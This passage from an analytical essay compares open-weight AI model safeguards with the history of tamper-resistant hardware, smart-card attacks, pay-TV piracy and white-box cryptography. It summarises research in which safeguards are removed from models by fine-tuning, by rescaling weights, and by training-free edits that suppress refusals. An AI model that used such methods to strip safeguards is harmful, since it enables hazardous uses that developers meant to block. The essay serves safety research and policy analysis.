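The lower row is probably too pessimistic about fine-tuning. Epoch AI's factor describes training a model from scratch, where a developer can adopt a better design. An attacker has to work with the design of the model he downloaded, so he benefits only from better ways of fine-tuning it. These methods may not improve threefold every year, though they could suddenly improve by much more if somebody discovers a new attack.

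The faster rate does apply to training a new model without the safeguard. The post's example is Evo 2, a model trained on DNA sequences at an estimated cost of 10 million dollars. If that cost falls by a factor of 4.2 each year, training an equivalent would cost less than 100,000 dollars in a little over three years and less than 10,000 in just under five. (The post says about four and six years, which is slower than its own rate implies.) If a model costs less than 741,000 dollars to train today, no safeguard could meet the three-year target at this rate, because an attacker could train a replacement for less than 10,000 dollars by the end of the three years.

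The calculation covers only the cost of computing. If an attacker also needs 15,000 dollars' worth of data that nobody has shared, removing the safeguard costs more than 10,000 dollars from the start, and falling hardware prices won't change that. The safeguard would then meet the target without improvement until someone shared the data.

The size of the model could matter just as much. The post assumes that the removal cost follows

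$$C = C_0\left(\frac{N}{N_0}\right)^{k}$$

where N is the number of parameters, and C₀ is the cost for a model with N₀ parameters. If k is 1, removal from a model a hundred times as large costs 20,000 dollars instead of 200. That would stay above 10,000 dollars for about two years at the slower rate of decline, and for six months at the faster one. To last three years, k would have to be about 1.07 at the slower rate and 1.8 at the faster. The author suspects that k may be below 1 for many safeguards, since larger models learn more from each example. The experiments on filtered models so far don't settle the matter.

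Three years is a doubtful target for one developer acting alone. If an unprotected substitute will appear in seven months, the safeguard prevents nothing after that. To keep the cost of removal above 10,000 dollars for seven months, removal must cost about 12,000 dollars today at the slower rate of decline, or 23,000 at the faster. Either is far easier to engineer than the 741,000 dollars needed for three years at the faster rate, but the protection lasts only seven months. A three-year safeguard would be worthwhile only if nearly every developer of capable open models adopted something similar. According to the post, this would take either voluntary adoption or government mandates, and a single developer who declined could undermine either approach.

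## Keeping a secret versus preventing modification

How hard a protection is to remove depends on what it is supposed to prevent, and people use "tamper resistance" for at least three aims. *Confidentiality* means that the holder can't extract a secret from the object. *Integrity* means that somebody will notice an altered copy, or that it won't run. *Resistance to repurposing* means that the holder may alter the object but can't easily make it do one particular thing.

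An object can have one of these properties without the others. A banknote contains no secret, but a careful shopkeeper can spot an altered one. Cleaning alcohol resists repurposing because manufacturers add bitter or poisonous substances that are hard to remove. The buyer can still dilute it or burn it in a stove, but can't easily turn it into a drink.

### A bank card, a game console and a model

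| Aim | Bank card | Game console | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidentiality | The chip hides a secret key | The console hides the keys that decrypt games | The developer has published every weight |
| Integrity | The bank rejects a card that gives the wrong response | The console won't start software that its maker hasn't signed | An altered copy runs as well as the original |
| Resistance to repurposing | Matters little, because the money is in an account at the bank | The owner shouldn't be able to play copied games | The user may fine-tune the model but shouldn't get its help with, say, toxins |

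The console resists repurposing, such as playing copied games, only because its owner can't read its keys or run his own software on it. A model's safeguard is also meant to resist repurposing, but it has to do so without either protection, because the developer has published the weights and can't stop an altered copy from running. The good record of bank cards is mostly a record of hiding a short key, so it is weaker evidence for model safeguards than it looks.

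The developer of a model that refuses to discuss toxins wants to stop Anna from getting the model to use its knowledge of them. The refusal may look like keeping a secret, but the developer doesn't mind if she finds out which weights encode that knowledge.

### Who does the checking

Protecting integrity requires a verifier that the attacker doesn't control. Bob could alter his set-top box's tamper check because it was part of the program on his own box. A program that checks itself in many places takes more work to alter, but the attacker still controls the machine.

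The verifier can be remote, like the bank's computer, which a card thief can't reach. It can also be a part of the object that the holder can't change, like the chip that starts a console. The console's owner has physical access to the chip, so this works only as long as the chip withstands physical attack.

### Signing a model's weights

A digital signature lets anyone check who published a file and whether it has changed since. The first step in signing is to calculate a *hash*, a short number computed from the file that changes if even one bit of the file changes. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025) describe how this works for a model in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*. The developer hashes every file in the release, including the weights and configuration files, and lists the hashes. A program then signs the list with a private key that only the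 developer has. The user hashes the downloaded files, compares the results with the list, and checks the list's signature with the developer's public key.

Suppose Ben, who runs a school's computers, downloads the company's model from a site where an intruder has replaced the weights with a version that insults pupils. The new weights' hashes don't match the company's signed list, and the intruder can't sign a new list without the company's private key. If Ben checks the signature and hashes, he finds out before any pupil uses the model. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from CoSAI, an industry coalition on AI security, claims that this completely removes the risk of a malicious distributor altering the model. That is true only if Ben makes these checks and has the company's real public key.

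The signature doesn't stop Anna from altering her own copy. The weights run whether or not anyone checks the signature, so she can ignore or delete it. CoSAI recommends that anyone who fine-tunes a model attach a new signature. If Anna signs her stripped model, her signature will be valid, because it only proves that the file is the one she signed.

In practice Ben may not be able to check either. Most people who run models on their own computers use a compressed copy, usually made by a third party, and the developer's signature covers only the original. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) examined 198 of the most-downloaded repositories of compressed models on Hugging Face. None recorded enough for an outsider to repeat the compression and confirm that the copy came from the signed weights. The third party can sign its copy, but a dishonest one could also sign a doctored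 copy. The problem is largely one of record-keeping, because the common file format has no field for some of the necessary settings. When Liu and Tsai worked out the missing settings for four of the repositories, they reproduced seven of eight files exactly.

Even when the original model is signed, users often have to arrange the signature check themselves. Nvidia signs the models in its catalogue, but *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026) reports that enforcing the check when a server downloads a model is still manual.

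### Secure boot

A signature is more useful to a manufacturer if the machine refuses to run anything unsigned, which is the idea of secure boot. The NSA's *Guidance for Managing UEFI Secure Boot* (2025) describes the version in ordinary PCs. When the computer starts, its built-in software checks each program before running it. It blocks any program that matches a list of banned signatures and hashes, and runs any other program only if it matches a list of approved ones. The last program it checks is the bootloader, which usually checks the core of the operating system in the same way.

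A chain of keys protects the lists. Changing a list requires a signature from one of a few exchange keys, and changing the exchange keys requires a signature from the single platform key. Whoever controls the platform key can therefore decide what the machine will run. A PC's owner can install their own keys, and the NSA describes the goal as running only programs that the system's owner trusts. A console maker uses the same kind of chain but keeps control of the keys, so the console runs programs that the maker trusts.

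Secure boot on Anna's PC protects her from malicious software that would otherwise load before the operating system, but it doesn't protect other people from what she does with the PC. And it checks programs, whereas a model's weights are data that an approved program can load.

An outsider also can't rely on what the machine reports about itself. The NSA recounts that on computers infected with the BlackLotus malware, secure boot appeared to be on and enforcing its rules when it had stopped enforcing them partway through startup. Secure boot by itself cannot prove its state to anyone else.

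### Attestation

*Attestation* provides that proof. Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, in *RFC 9334*, a description of how attestation works across a network, give the example of a bank's computer that refuses to deal with any machine not known to be in a good state. A typical exchange goes like this:

1. The bank sends the machine a random number, so that the machine can't reuse an old proof.
2. A protected component hashes the first program before it starts. That program hashes the next one, and so on up to the banking software.
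3. The protected component signs the hashes and the random number with a key that the machine's owner can't read.
4. A verifier checks the signature, confirms that the key belongs to genuine hardware, and compares the hashes with those of approved software.
5. The bank sees the result and decides whether to go ahead.

Attestation depends on the secrecy of the signing key. If the owner extracts it, he can sign the hashes of approved software while running something else. Attestation therefore reduces protecting a large program to hiding one small key, which hardware makers have more experience with.

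The method can cover models. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) describes a system that hashes a model's weights inside protected hardware and signs the hash, so that someone such as a regulator can confirm which model produced an answer. A hospital could use this to prove that it runs an unaltered model.

But attestation works only when somebody can refuse the user something, as the bank can refuse to move the money. Anna needs nobody's approval to read an answer on her own screen. A cloud company could demand proof that a model is unaltered before renting her a processor, but she could then rent from another company or buy her own.

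### Missing, suppressed and hard to relearn

Since integrity can't constrain Anna, the safeguard has to make the model itself unhelpful for the harmful purpose. Whether that lasts depends on whether the model never learned the relevant knowledge or learned it and was trained not to use it. It also depends on how hard the knowledge is to teach.

People differ in the same way. A Brazilian who pretends not to speak Portuguese still knows it, so no one has to teach him the language to get him to speak it. A Spaniard who has never studied Portuguese doesn't know it, but he could learn it much faster than a Korean could.

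The models that O'Brien and colleagues trained on filtered data are closest to the Spaniard or the Korean, and the difference between those two matters. Glarou and Jaggi got their twentyfold gain over filtering alone by making medicine harder to learn. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step in the opposite direction on some of the filtered-out documents, which made the model worse at predicting them. Applying a standard unlearning method to the filtered model after training multiplied the amount of data an attacker needed by only about one and a half.

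Even with this gain, the attacker needed only 2.09 million tokens of medical text, which is roughly 1.5 million words and about 0.01 percent of the text used to train the model. The advantage also faded in a longer attack. By the end, the model did about as well on medical questions as one trained on text from which only individual medical words had been removed.

Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) prove in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* that the amount of information in a released model can't by itself guarantee that learning the missing knowledge will take any minimum number of training steps. One of their examples amounts to a model that has learned to recognise every relevant feature of a question but whose last layer somebody has set to zero. Its output contains no information about the right answers, yet in the simplest case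 a single training step restores them.

Their more practical point is that the same model can be quick or slow to train depending on how its weights are written down. Take a toy model whose output is a × b. With a = b = 1 the output is 1, and with a = 10 and b = 0.1 it is also 1. A training step changes each number in proportion to the other, so a small step changes the output in proportion to

$$a^2 + b^2$$

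This is 2 in the first case and about 100 in the second, so although the two models give the same output, the same step moves the second model's output about fifty times as far.

Rosati and colleagues applied a rescaling of this kind to the models of O'Brien and colleagues, trained them briefly on hazardous biology questions, and tested them on held-out questions. The unfiltered model got 60 percent right and the filtered model 45 percent, but the filtered model reached 54 percent after rescaling. On the training questions, the rescaled model matched the unfiltered one.

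The results don't quite support the conclusion that filtering may give little or no tamper resistance. The attack lasted only 293 steps and used the simplest training method, and results varied by several points across three runs per setting. On the held-back questions, which are the better test of knowledge, rescaling closed a little over half of the gap. Still, some of filtering's apparent advantage, when measured in steps, seems likely to come from the arrangement of the weights, which an attacker can change with almost no effort.

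### Attacks that need no training

Suppressed knowledge is less secure, because an attacker may not have to train the model to recover it. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, tested this on two defences designed to withstand fine-tuning: TAR, which simulates the attack before release, and SEAM, which is meant to make harmful fine-tuning ruin the model's general abilities. The more successful of their two attacks directly edits the model to weaken its tendency to refuse. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests that an 8-billion-parameter Llama model answered before and after that edit, on three standard sets of requests.

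| Model | BeaverTails | AdvBench | HarmBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| No added defence | 13 → 85 | 5 → 97 | 7 → 97 |
| SEAM | 2 → 73 | 0 → 96 | 1 → 93 |
| TAR | 5 → 26 | 4 → 62 | 29 → 33 |

SEAM gave almost no protection. This attack brings the computing and data terms in the cost formula for a model's rating close to zero.

The figures are high partly because Kuo and colleagues tried 96 variants of the edit and counted a request as answered if any variant worked. But an attacker doesn't need all 96. With ten variants chosen in advance using other requests, the rates against SEAM were 70, 96 and 93 percent.

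TAR did better, but how much better is unclear. Kuo and colleagues report its HarmBench result as 33 percent in one place and 77 percent in another. In a separate set of trials with the same Llama model, TAR failed on 83 percent of BeaverTails requests rather than 26 percent. TAR also lowered the model's score on a general knowledge test from 68 to 47 percent, so the model may seem more resistant partly because it is less capable.

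*Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* reports the same pattern in three other models, where attacks that involved no further training substantially increased harmful responses. One of the models had a self-destructing safeguard, and another had gone through "safety pretraining", which builds in safe behaviour from the start of training.

As in the earlier tests with harmless fine-tuning, the answers must already have been in the models. The defences had made it harder to train the model towards harmful answers, but the attackers didn't need to train it. (An automatic grader judged whether each answer was harmful, not whether it was correct, so the tests don't show how useful the answers were.)

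Kuo and colleagues also built a defence that simulates this edit during training. It reduced the edit's success rate on the Llama model from 99 to 65 percent but did not protect against fine-tuning. Combined with TAR, it helped against both, but the edit still succeeded 67 percent of the time.

Leaving the knowledge out avoids this problem, but developers can't always do it. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* finds that filtering works best for whole fields of science and has failed for some narrower topics. Whether it works for hacking is an open question, because the knowledge needed to attack a system is hard to separate from the knowledge needed to defend it.

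### Encrypted weights in attested hardware

A developer could instead keep the weights secret, even from people who run the model on their own computers. Anna would download an encrypted file, which is useless without its key. Her computer's processor would have an *enclave*, an area whose contents even the machine's owner can't read. The enclave would prove to the developer's server that it was genuine and running the approved program, a process called attestation, and the server would then send it the key. The model would run inside the enclave, and Anna would see only its answers. Birkholz and colleagues include keeping a model secret among the uses of attestation, and list the customer among the possible attackers.

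Much of the technology exists. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, describes processors with encryption keys built into the hardware, including Nvidia's H100, a data-centre processor. The slowdown can be small. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) reports that encrypting traffic between processors adds under 7 percent overhead for an 8-billion-parameter model and close to zero for a 70-billion-parameter model.

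However, few people have an H100 at home, and *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) notes that most such systems still work only on a computer's main processor, which is slow for large models. *Amulet* (2025) describes a way to use an ordinary graphics processor on users' own devices. Its enclave disguises the decrypted weights, has the graphics processor do the heavy arithmetic on them, and then converts the results back.

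Encryption without special hardware is much weaker. *CryptoTensors* (2025) describes an encrypted file format for models that needs only ordinary software on the user's computer. Someone who copies the file but has no key can't read the weights. A customer who is entitled to run the model can in principle copy the decrypted weights from memory, just as someone who can play a DVD can copy the decrypted film.

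The enclave restores confidentiality, and the other two aims follow from it, as they do on a console. Anna can't fine-tune or edit weights that she can't reach. The developer can put a filter in the same enclave, where she can't switch it off. She can still try to get harmful answers with cleverly worded requests, as users of any hosted model can. If the key expires regularly, the developer can withdraw the model by refusing to renew the key.

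In return, users lose nearly all the freedoms that open weights give them. They can't study the weights, adapt them to a minority language, compress them for a cheaper computer, keep using them after the developer's server closes or pass them on to others. *Separating Intelligence from Inference* (2026) proposes licences tied to hardware so that weights can't move from one device to another. Outside safety researchers would need the developer's permission for work they can now do freely on models such as DeepSeek's R1. A developer could allow some fine-tuning inside the enclave, but its software would have to identify harmful changes, as the staff of a hosted service do now.

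This leaves a closed model that runs on the customer's premises, which can still be useful, for instance to a hospital that doesn't want to send patients' records to an AI company. But the protection also depends on who has the hardware. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* points out that these systems rely on cloud companies to guard the machines against physical attack. If the machine were in Anna's home, Anna would be guarding it. If she or anyone else extracted the weights from one enclave and published them, the model would become open-weight.

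## Attacks on smart cards and secure chips

Encrypted weights on Anna's own computer would stay secret only as long as a chip could keep a key from her. Chip makers and the people who defeat their chips have worked on that problem for decades. A *secure chip* is a small computer that stores secret keys and uses them without outputting them. Secure chips are in bank cards, passports and the hardware keys that people use to log in to websites.

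When Carla pays in a shop, the terminal sends her card a different challenge each time, so a thief can't reuse a recorded response. To answer a new challenge, he needs the key stored in the chip, and the chip has no command for reading it out.

### Probing, faults and measurement

An attacker can remove the chip's plastic and resin, photograph the circuit through a microscope, and find the wires that carry data between the memory and the processor. The attacker then touches one of these wires with a needle whose tip is less than a ten-thousandth of a millimetre wide and records the data. Kömmerling and Kuhn's *Design Principles for Tamper-Resistant Smartcard Processors* (1999) says this kind of work takes hours or weeks in a specialised laboratory.

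Attackers can also make the chip malfunction. A very short disturbance of its power supply or clock signal can cause it to carry out the wrong instruction. If the chip skips an instruction to stop when the PIN is wrong, it continues as though the PIN were right.

He can also leave the chip running normally and measure it. Its power consumption, its radio emissions and the time it takes all vary slightly with the data it is processing. If a chip took a microsecond longer for every 1 in its key than for every 0, someone with a good enough clock could work out the key. (Secure chips also have ordinary software bugs, which attackers exploit much as they would on any computer.)

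Attacks that induce faults or take measurements usually require detailed knowledge of the chip, which attackers often get by opening a few chips first. But Kömmerling and Kuhn write that once an attack on one type of card is ready, repeating it on another card of the same type can take seconds. The card still works afterwards, so its owner has no reason to cancel it.

### Anderson and Kuhn's three classes of attacker

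Manufacturers in the 1990s made strong claims for their chips, and few outsiders had tested them. Anderson and Kuhn (1996), in *Tamper Resistance*, described attacks on many of them. They used three classes of attacker, which they took from IBM engineers:

- Class I, *clever outsiders*, are often very intelligent but may not know the system well, and have only moderately sophisticated equipment.
- Class II, *knowledgeable insiders*, have specialist training, good instruments and potential access to most of the system.
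- Class III, *funded organisations*, can put together teams of specialists with the most advanced tools, and may hire insiders.

These classes are hard to separate in practice. The doctoral student who attacked the laundry card was a clever outsider, but she used her university's microscope. Anderson and Kuhn mention students who got access to professional equipment this way. They also suggest that pay-TV pirates used focused ion beams, which can cut and redraw the wires on a chip. Such a machine cost several million dollars, but anyone could rent time on one. By 1999 a modern machine cost less than half a million dollars and could be rented for a few hundred dollars an hour.

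Anderson and Kuhn thought the critical question was whether an attacker could get unsupervised access to the device. Banks checked customers' PINs with a sort of computerised safe. A service engineer could have disabled its alarm on one visit and taken the keys on the next, but this didn't worry banks much because they kept the device in a supervised room. A pay-TV subscriber, however, has the smart card at home and can buy several more to practise on.

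Their best evidence was Kuhn's attack on the DS5002FP, a chip from Dallas Semiconductor. A European signals agency had described the product line as the most secure on general sale. The chip kept its key inside but stored most of its program, encrypted, in ordinary memory outside. Kuhn fed it guesses at encrypted instructions and watched how it reacted. Because the chip encrypted data one byte at a time, he had few possibilities to try, and his equipment could test more than 300 a second. Eventually he learned enough to make the chip output everything in its memory, without opening it or finding a flaw in its encryption method. The attack counted as class I because the project took less than three months in a student laboratory and the equipment, apart from a personal computer, cost about 300 dollars.

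A senior official who read a draft of Anderson and Kuhn's paper agreed that a chip's contents can't be kept from a capable, motivated opponent, and that "at most one can impose cost and delay". The only exceptions Anderson and Kuhn knew of were sensors for verifying arms treaties. Engineers sealed the nuclear-test sensors in steel tubes, lowered them into boreholes and filled the holes with concrete, and inspectors could visit without notice. These sensors only had to reveal tampering, though, and Anderson and Kuhn thought that keeping a key secret with near certainty took explosives and a guard.

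A list of successful attacks can't show what share of chips would have resisted attack. Still, if $300 worth of equipment was enough to break a chip with that reputation, buyers had little reason to trust the reputations of other chips.

### Countermeasures that sometimes helped the attacker

Kömmerling and Kuhn proposed several cheap improvements. Many attacks need the chip to perform a given step at a predictable moment, so one proposal was to make it pause at random. The external clock keeps ticking, but on average the chip advances only on every fourth tick. The probability that it has completed exactly n steps after c ticks is approximately

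$$P(n) \approx \sqrt{\frac{8}{\pi c}}\; e^{-\frac{8}{c}\left(n-\frac{c}{4}\right)^2}$$

After 1,000 ticks the chip will almost certainly have completed between 200 and 300 steps. Even the most likely number, 250, has a probability of only about 5 percent, so an attacker who aims a fault at one step will miss at least nineteen times out of twenty. This is an obstacle if each attempt takes a minute or might ruin the card, but it matters much less if a machine can repeat the attempt all night.

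They also proposed stopping the chip from reading straight through its memory. Attackers had found that cutting the right wire disabled jumps in the program, so the chip stepped through every address and put the contents on wires they were already watching. In the new design, the chip would reset itself if it went more than 127 bytes without a jump.

Some existing protections made attacks easier or could be bypassed. Some cards added up the contents of their entire memory after every restart to check for changes, so an attacker monitoring the data wires could read the whole memory each time he switched the card on. Other chips had a fine wire mesh on top to detect probing, but in one of them the data wires ran a few micrometres beyond the mesh, where a needle could reach them. In some designs the mesh only set a warning flag for the card's software to act on, which was useless if the attacker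 had already disabled the software.

Alarms can also go off by mistake. One family of cards had a sensor for unusually slow clock signals, which are useful to attackers. But the clock signal also fluctuates whenever someone puts a card into a reader, and this caused so many false alarms that the card's operating system stopped using the sensor. A card issuer loses more when a thousand honest customers' cards fail at the till than it does from one attacker.

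A smart card has no battery, so an attacker can take as long as he needs to disable its alarms before he switches it on. Kömmerling and Kuhn saw no really effective short-term protection against a carefully planned attack with an ion beam.

### Pay-television cards

Pay-TV companies sent the same scrambled broadcast to every home and gave each subscriber a card that unlocked it. On some early systems, a new card could unlock every channel, and the company then sent signals over the air to switch off the ones the customer hadn't paid for. Changing the card's memory required a higher voltage, supplied through a separate metal contact. Subscribers covered that contact with tape so that the card couldn't record the switch-off signals, which let them keep watching after they cancelled their subscriptions.

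Manufacturers responded by generating the higher voltage inside the chip. Tape no longer worked, and an attacker now needed a microscope and a tool such as a laser to destroy the right component. This stopped many amateurs but not commercial pirates. Kömmerling and Kuhn report that, from around 1994, pirates reverse-engineered almost every type of card processor used for European pay-TV, and later for American and Asian systems too. They sold clone cards that let viewers watch the channels without paying the broadcaster.

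Card designers then added custom encryption circuits, which pirates could copy only by reconstructing several thousand transistors. The designers also stored many keys and variations of the encryption method in each card, and the broadcaster switched between them every few weeks. Listening to a card couldn't reveal the next variation before it came into use, but reading out the whole memory could. By 1999 the industry had replaced its chip technology several times, and Kömmerling and Kuhn expected the race between designers and pirates to continue.

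The race could still be worth running. Suppose pirates deprive a broadcaster of L euros a month, replacing every card costs R, and the new cards hold for m months. The replacement then gains the broadcaster

$$G = m \times L - R$$

With invented but plausible numbers, a broadcaster that issues 2 million new cards at 8 euros each spends 16 million euros. If 100,000 households use clones and would pay 20 euros a month if they couldn't, piracy costs the broadcaster 2 million euros a month. The new cards pay for themselves if they stay unbroken for eight months. If they stay unbroken for two years, the broadcaster is 32 million euros better off, and if pirates break them in three months, it is 10 million worse off.

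The calculation works because viewers pay for future programmes. Once the broadcaster changes its keys, old clone cards stop working, however well they were made.

### EUCLEAK

Manufacturers have made their chips much better since the 1990s, and independent laboratories now test them for certification. Roche (2024), in *EUCLEAK*, described a flaw in the software library that Infineon supplies with its security chips. The laboratories had missed it for 14 years, through about 80 certification evaluations at the two highest levels of resistance to attack.

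Roche demonstrated the attack on a YubiKey 5Ci, one of the hardware keys people use for logging in. The website sends the key a challenge, and the key signs it. If h is a number calculated from the challenge, d is the secret key and k is a random number that the chip uses only once, then part of the signature is

$$s = k^{-1}(h + rd) \bmod N$$

Here N is a fixed public number, and the website receives both s and a second number, r, that the chip calculates from k. Anyone who learns k for a single signature can rearrange the equation and calculate the secret:

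$$d = r^{-1}(ks - h) \bmod N$$

The chip calculates k⁻¹ by a long series of divisions. On Infineon's chips, how long these took depended on the numbers involved. Roche held a small probe near the chip, recorded its radio emissions for a few minutes, and worked out the timing of each step. He then needed about 24 hours to compute the secret, and thought better software could cut this to under an hour.

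He estimates that the equipment cost about 10,000 euros, including the computer. For the YubiKey, he used an oscilloscope that added roughly 30,000 euros, though he was confident that a cheaper one would have worked. Finding the attack took two years of on-and-off work. He first had to practise on a similar smart card that let him choose the secret key, so he could check his guesses. Repeating the attack also takes skill. In *Adventures in EM Side-channel Attacks*, Kondziela (2025) describes how a request to duplicate it was a job for the hardware specialists at the security firm NCC Group.

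Attack-potential scores can only cover attacks that somebody has thought of, and as far as Roche knew, nobody had ever shown that this method of calculating k⁻¹ could leak a secret in this way. The certifiers missed the flaw, and so had researchers who described the method as safe in an academic paper four years earlier.

Yet the practical damage seems to have been small. A thief has to get hold of the victim's key, open its plastic case, make the recording and return the key before the victim notices. Roche opened two cases in minutes or less but didn't try to make them look new again. For many accounts the thief also needs the password. A website can limit the damage by checking a counter that goes up with every login. After the thief uses his copy, the count on the real key is too low, and the website can lock the account when the owner next logs in. Heise's *Yubikey cloning attack* gives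 the flaw's severity score as 4.9 out of 10, a medium risk. Roche advised people to keep using their YubiKeys because the keys protect against the far more common danger of fake login pages.

Yubico was already replacing Infineon's library with its own when Roche reported the flaw in April 2024, and released the change in May. Infineon had a working patch by July. Someone with an older key can remove it from an account and register a new one. A secret stolen from the old key then no longer works for that account.

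### Server enclaves

The enclaves that could run a developer's encrypted model are much larger than a smart card. A model doesn't fit inside the processor, so most of it has to be stored encrypted in separate memory chips, much as the Dallas chip stored its program.

In October 2025 academic researchers published an attack called TEE.fail on enclaves in current Intel and AMD servers. They built a device for less than 1,000 dollars, placed it between the processor and its memory, and recorded the encrypted traffic. Because the processors always encrypted the same data at the same address in the same way, the researchers could use repetitions in the traffic to recover secret keys. In some cases these included the keys that a machine uses for attestation, which proves to outsiders that it is running approved software. The attacker has to open the server and control its software, and Intel and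 AMD don't claim to protect against this kind of physical attack.

A customer who ran encrypted weights on his own server would have that access. He could use a stolen attestation key to trick the developer into sending him the weights' decryption key, then publish the weights before the developer stopped trusting his machine.

### The Xbox One

The Xbox One, which Microsoft launched in 2013, is the best-known counterexample to the claim that owners eventually break the security of every device. Six years later, in *Guarding Against Physical Attacks*, a talk about the console's design, Chen (2019) said that pirates had modified every earlier game console but not this one.

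At the 2026 RE//verse conference, the security researcher Markus Gaasedelen presented Bliss, an attack on the Xbox One that TechSpot (2026) calls the first public, reproducible breach of the console's hardware defences. He targeted the boot ROM, the first program the console runs, which Microsoft built permanently into the chip. Two precisely timed voltage drops made the chip skip the step that protects its memory and then jump to data he had supplied. He could then run any software and decrypt the console's games. Schneier (2026), in *Microsoft Xbox One Hacked*, reports Gaasedelen's claim that Microsoft can't patch the flaw.

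Microsoft had expected attackers to get through some of the console's other defences. RE//verse's summary of the talk, *Hacking the Xbox One* (2026), explains that each layer of software had its own protection and that the keys changed between versions, so someone who broke one version couldn't decrypt the next. The boot ROM was the only critical program that Microsoft couldn't replace, so its engineers kept it very small and made it check itself repeatedly and pause at random, much as Kömmerling and Kuhn had recommended for smart cards. Semiconductor Engineering's *Breaking The “Unhackable” Xbox One* says the attack took from about 100,000 to millions of restarts. At one restart a second, a million would take less than twelve days.

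So the claim is still true, but it isn't very informative without a date. The Xbox One went unhacked for over twelve years, and Microsoft had released its successor in 2020, so the protection had probably served Microsoft's purposes. TweakTown's *12 years after release, the Xbox One has finally been hacked* (2026) also describes the attack as complex, limited to the original console and impractical for widespread use. Gaasedelen can decrypt a game, but an unmodified Xbox still won't start a pirated copy, so every player who wants to run one has to attack their own console.

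Good engineering may be only part of the reason the Xbox One's protection lasted more than a few years. Many of its games also came out for PC, where pirates could often get them more easily, so fewer skilled people may have tried to break the console. Its record still refutes the idea that protected hardware is always broken within a few years. It is less encouraging for open-weight models, which have nothing like the console's hidden keys.

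### Why banks kept using breakable chips

A bank can tolerate breakable cards if breaking one costs more than the thief can take before the bank blocks the account. Suppose a criminal steals Carla's card and extracts its key with ten hours on an ion beam rented at 300 dollars an hour. That costs him 3,000 dollars, before paying anyone who knows how to use the machine. Carla notices that the card is missing, or the bank notices unusual payments, and the bank blocks the account after he has taken 1,000 dollars. He has lost at least 2,000 dollars and would have to repeat the extraction for the next card.

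An attacker gains even less if he attacks his own bank card instead. Kömmerling and Kuhn point out that the owner of a bank card already has all the access that its keys provide, so a difficult attack would only let him spend his own money.

This works only if the cards don't share an important secret. Anderson and Kuhn warned about electronic wallets, an early form of digital cash in which every shop's terminal held secrets common to the whole system. They advised designers to make sure that breaking a moderate number of devices wouldn't be disastrous, and that the system could fall back on checking each payment against central records, with lists of blocked cards, as credit-card companies did.

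Pay-TV companies were in a weaker position. One broken card could yield clones for thousands of viewers, and the broadcaster couldn't see who was watching, because a satellite signal only travels one way. Even so, the broadcaster could make old cards useless by changing its keys or sending out new cards. The table compares both cases with a published model.

| Condition | Bank card | Pay-TV card | Published model |
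|---|---|---|---|
| A break affects only one copy | Yes, if each card has its own key | No, pirates can sell clones | No, anyone can use the stripped file |
| The issuer can cancel what the attacker obtained | Yes, by blocking the card | Yes, by changing keys or cards | No |
| The object expires | Yes, usually after a few years | Yes, at the next replacement | No |
| The issuer can see misuse | Often, because payments go through the bank | Rarely | No, because it runs on the user's machine |

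Broadcasters kept pay-TV profitable by cancelling cards and making them expire. A developer can't do either to a model it has published. It can put a stronger safeguard in its next model, as a broadcaster puts a better chip in its next card, but copies of the old model that people have already downloaded keep working.

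## The record of white-box cryptography and code obfuscators

A bank card keeps its key in a chip that is hard to open, but a streaming app on an ordinary laptop may have no such chip. *White-box cryptography* tries to hide the key in the program itself. Its designers assume a *white-box attacker*, who can read, run, pause and alter the program on a machine he controls. *ECDSA White-Box Implementations* (Barbu, Beullens and colleagues, 2022) lists contactless payments, cryptocurrency wallets and streaming services among the applications that face such attackers.

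### A key dissolved into tables

In 2002 Stanley Chow and three colleagues published a white-box design for AES, the most widely used standard cipher. AES scrambles a message 16 bytes at a time, in several rounds. In a typical round it combines each byte with a byte of the key, replaces the result using a public table S, and then mixes the bytes together. A programmer can merge the first two steps into one table with 256 entries:

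$$T(x) = S(x \oplus k)$$

Here x is a byte of the message, k is a byte of the key, and ⊕ compares two bytes bit by bit, giving a 1 wherever they differ. A program that uses T never needs to put k in memory. But an attacker can look up T(0), which equals S(k), and invert S to get k.

Chow and colleagues therefore disguised the tables. In simplified form, they chose two random scramblings, f and g, and stored

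$$T' = g \circ T \circ f^{-1}$$

This table takes an input already scrambled with f and gives an output scrambled with g. The next table starts by undoing g, so the scramblings cancel and the whole program still computes AES. A single scrambled table reveals nothing about k, because for every possible key byte, some pair of scramblings would have produced the same table. The full design turned a 16-byte key into about 750 kilobytes of tables.

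The weakness is that the attacker has all the tables. In 2004 Olivier Billet, Henri Gilbert and Charaf Ech-Chatbi analysed the tables for a whole round together. The disguises inside the round cancel out, leaving only those at its edges, which they could work out from the known structure of AES. They could recover the entire key in at most about 2³⁰ steps, roughly a billion, which is little work for an ordinary computer. Trying every key would take up to 2¹²⁸ steps. Researchers proposed many further designs, and others broke them, either soon afterwards or years later, according to *Defeating State-of-the-Art White-Box Countermeasures with Advanced Gray-Box Attacks* (Goubin, Rivain and Wang, 2020).

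### An attack that needs no understanding

Billet's attack requires knowing how the tables fit together. If a company kept its design secret, an attacker would first have to reconstruct it from the program. Bos, Hubain and colleagues write in *White-Box Cryptography* (2017) that this took significant reverse engineering.

In 2016 Bos and three colleagues presented *differential computation analysis* (DCA), which usually makes that work unnecessary. It is a software version of attacks that measure a chip's power consumption. The attacker runs the program on many messages and records the values it computes. He guesses one byte of the key, predicts a value that AES would compute for each message if the guess were right, and checks whether anything in the recordings varies with the predictions. The right guess usually gives the strongest match. A byte has 256 possible values and the key has 16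 bytes, so he needs at most 4,096 guesses. He doesn't have to know what any table does, because the scramblings often leave a statistical trace of the values they disguise.

In the slides for *hiding your white box designs is not enough*, one of the attack's inventors advised designers to forget about perfect security and make an attack cost more than it is worth to the attacker, which is the argument for cost imposition. He acknowledged that "our cheap attack" had made this harder. A company that had estimated the cost of an attack from the weeks of reverse engineering required now had to redo the estimate, including for products it had already sold.

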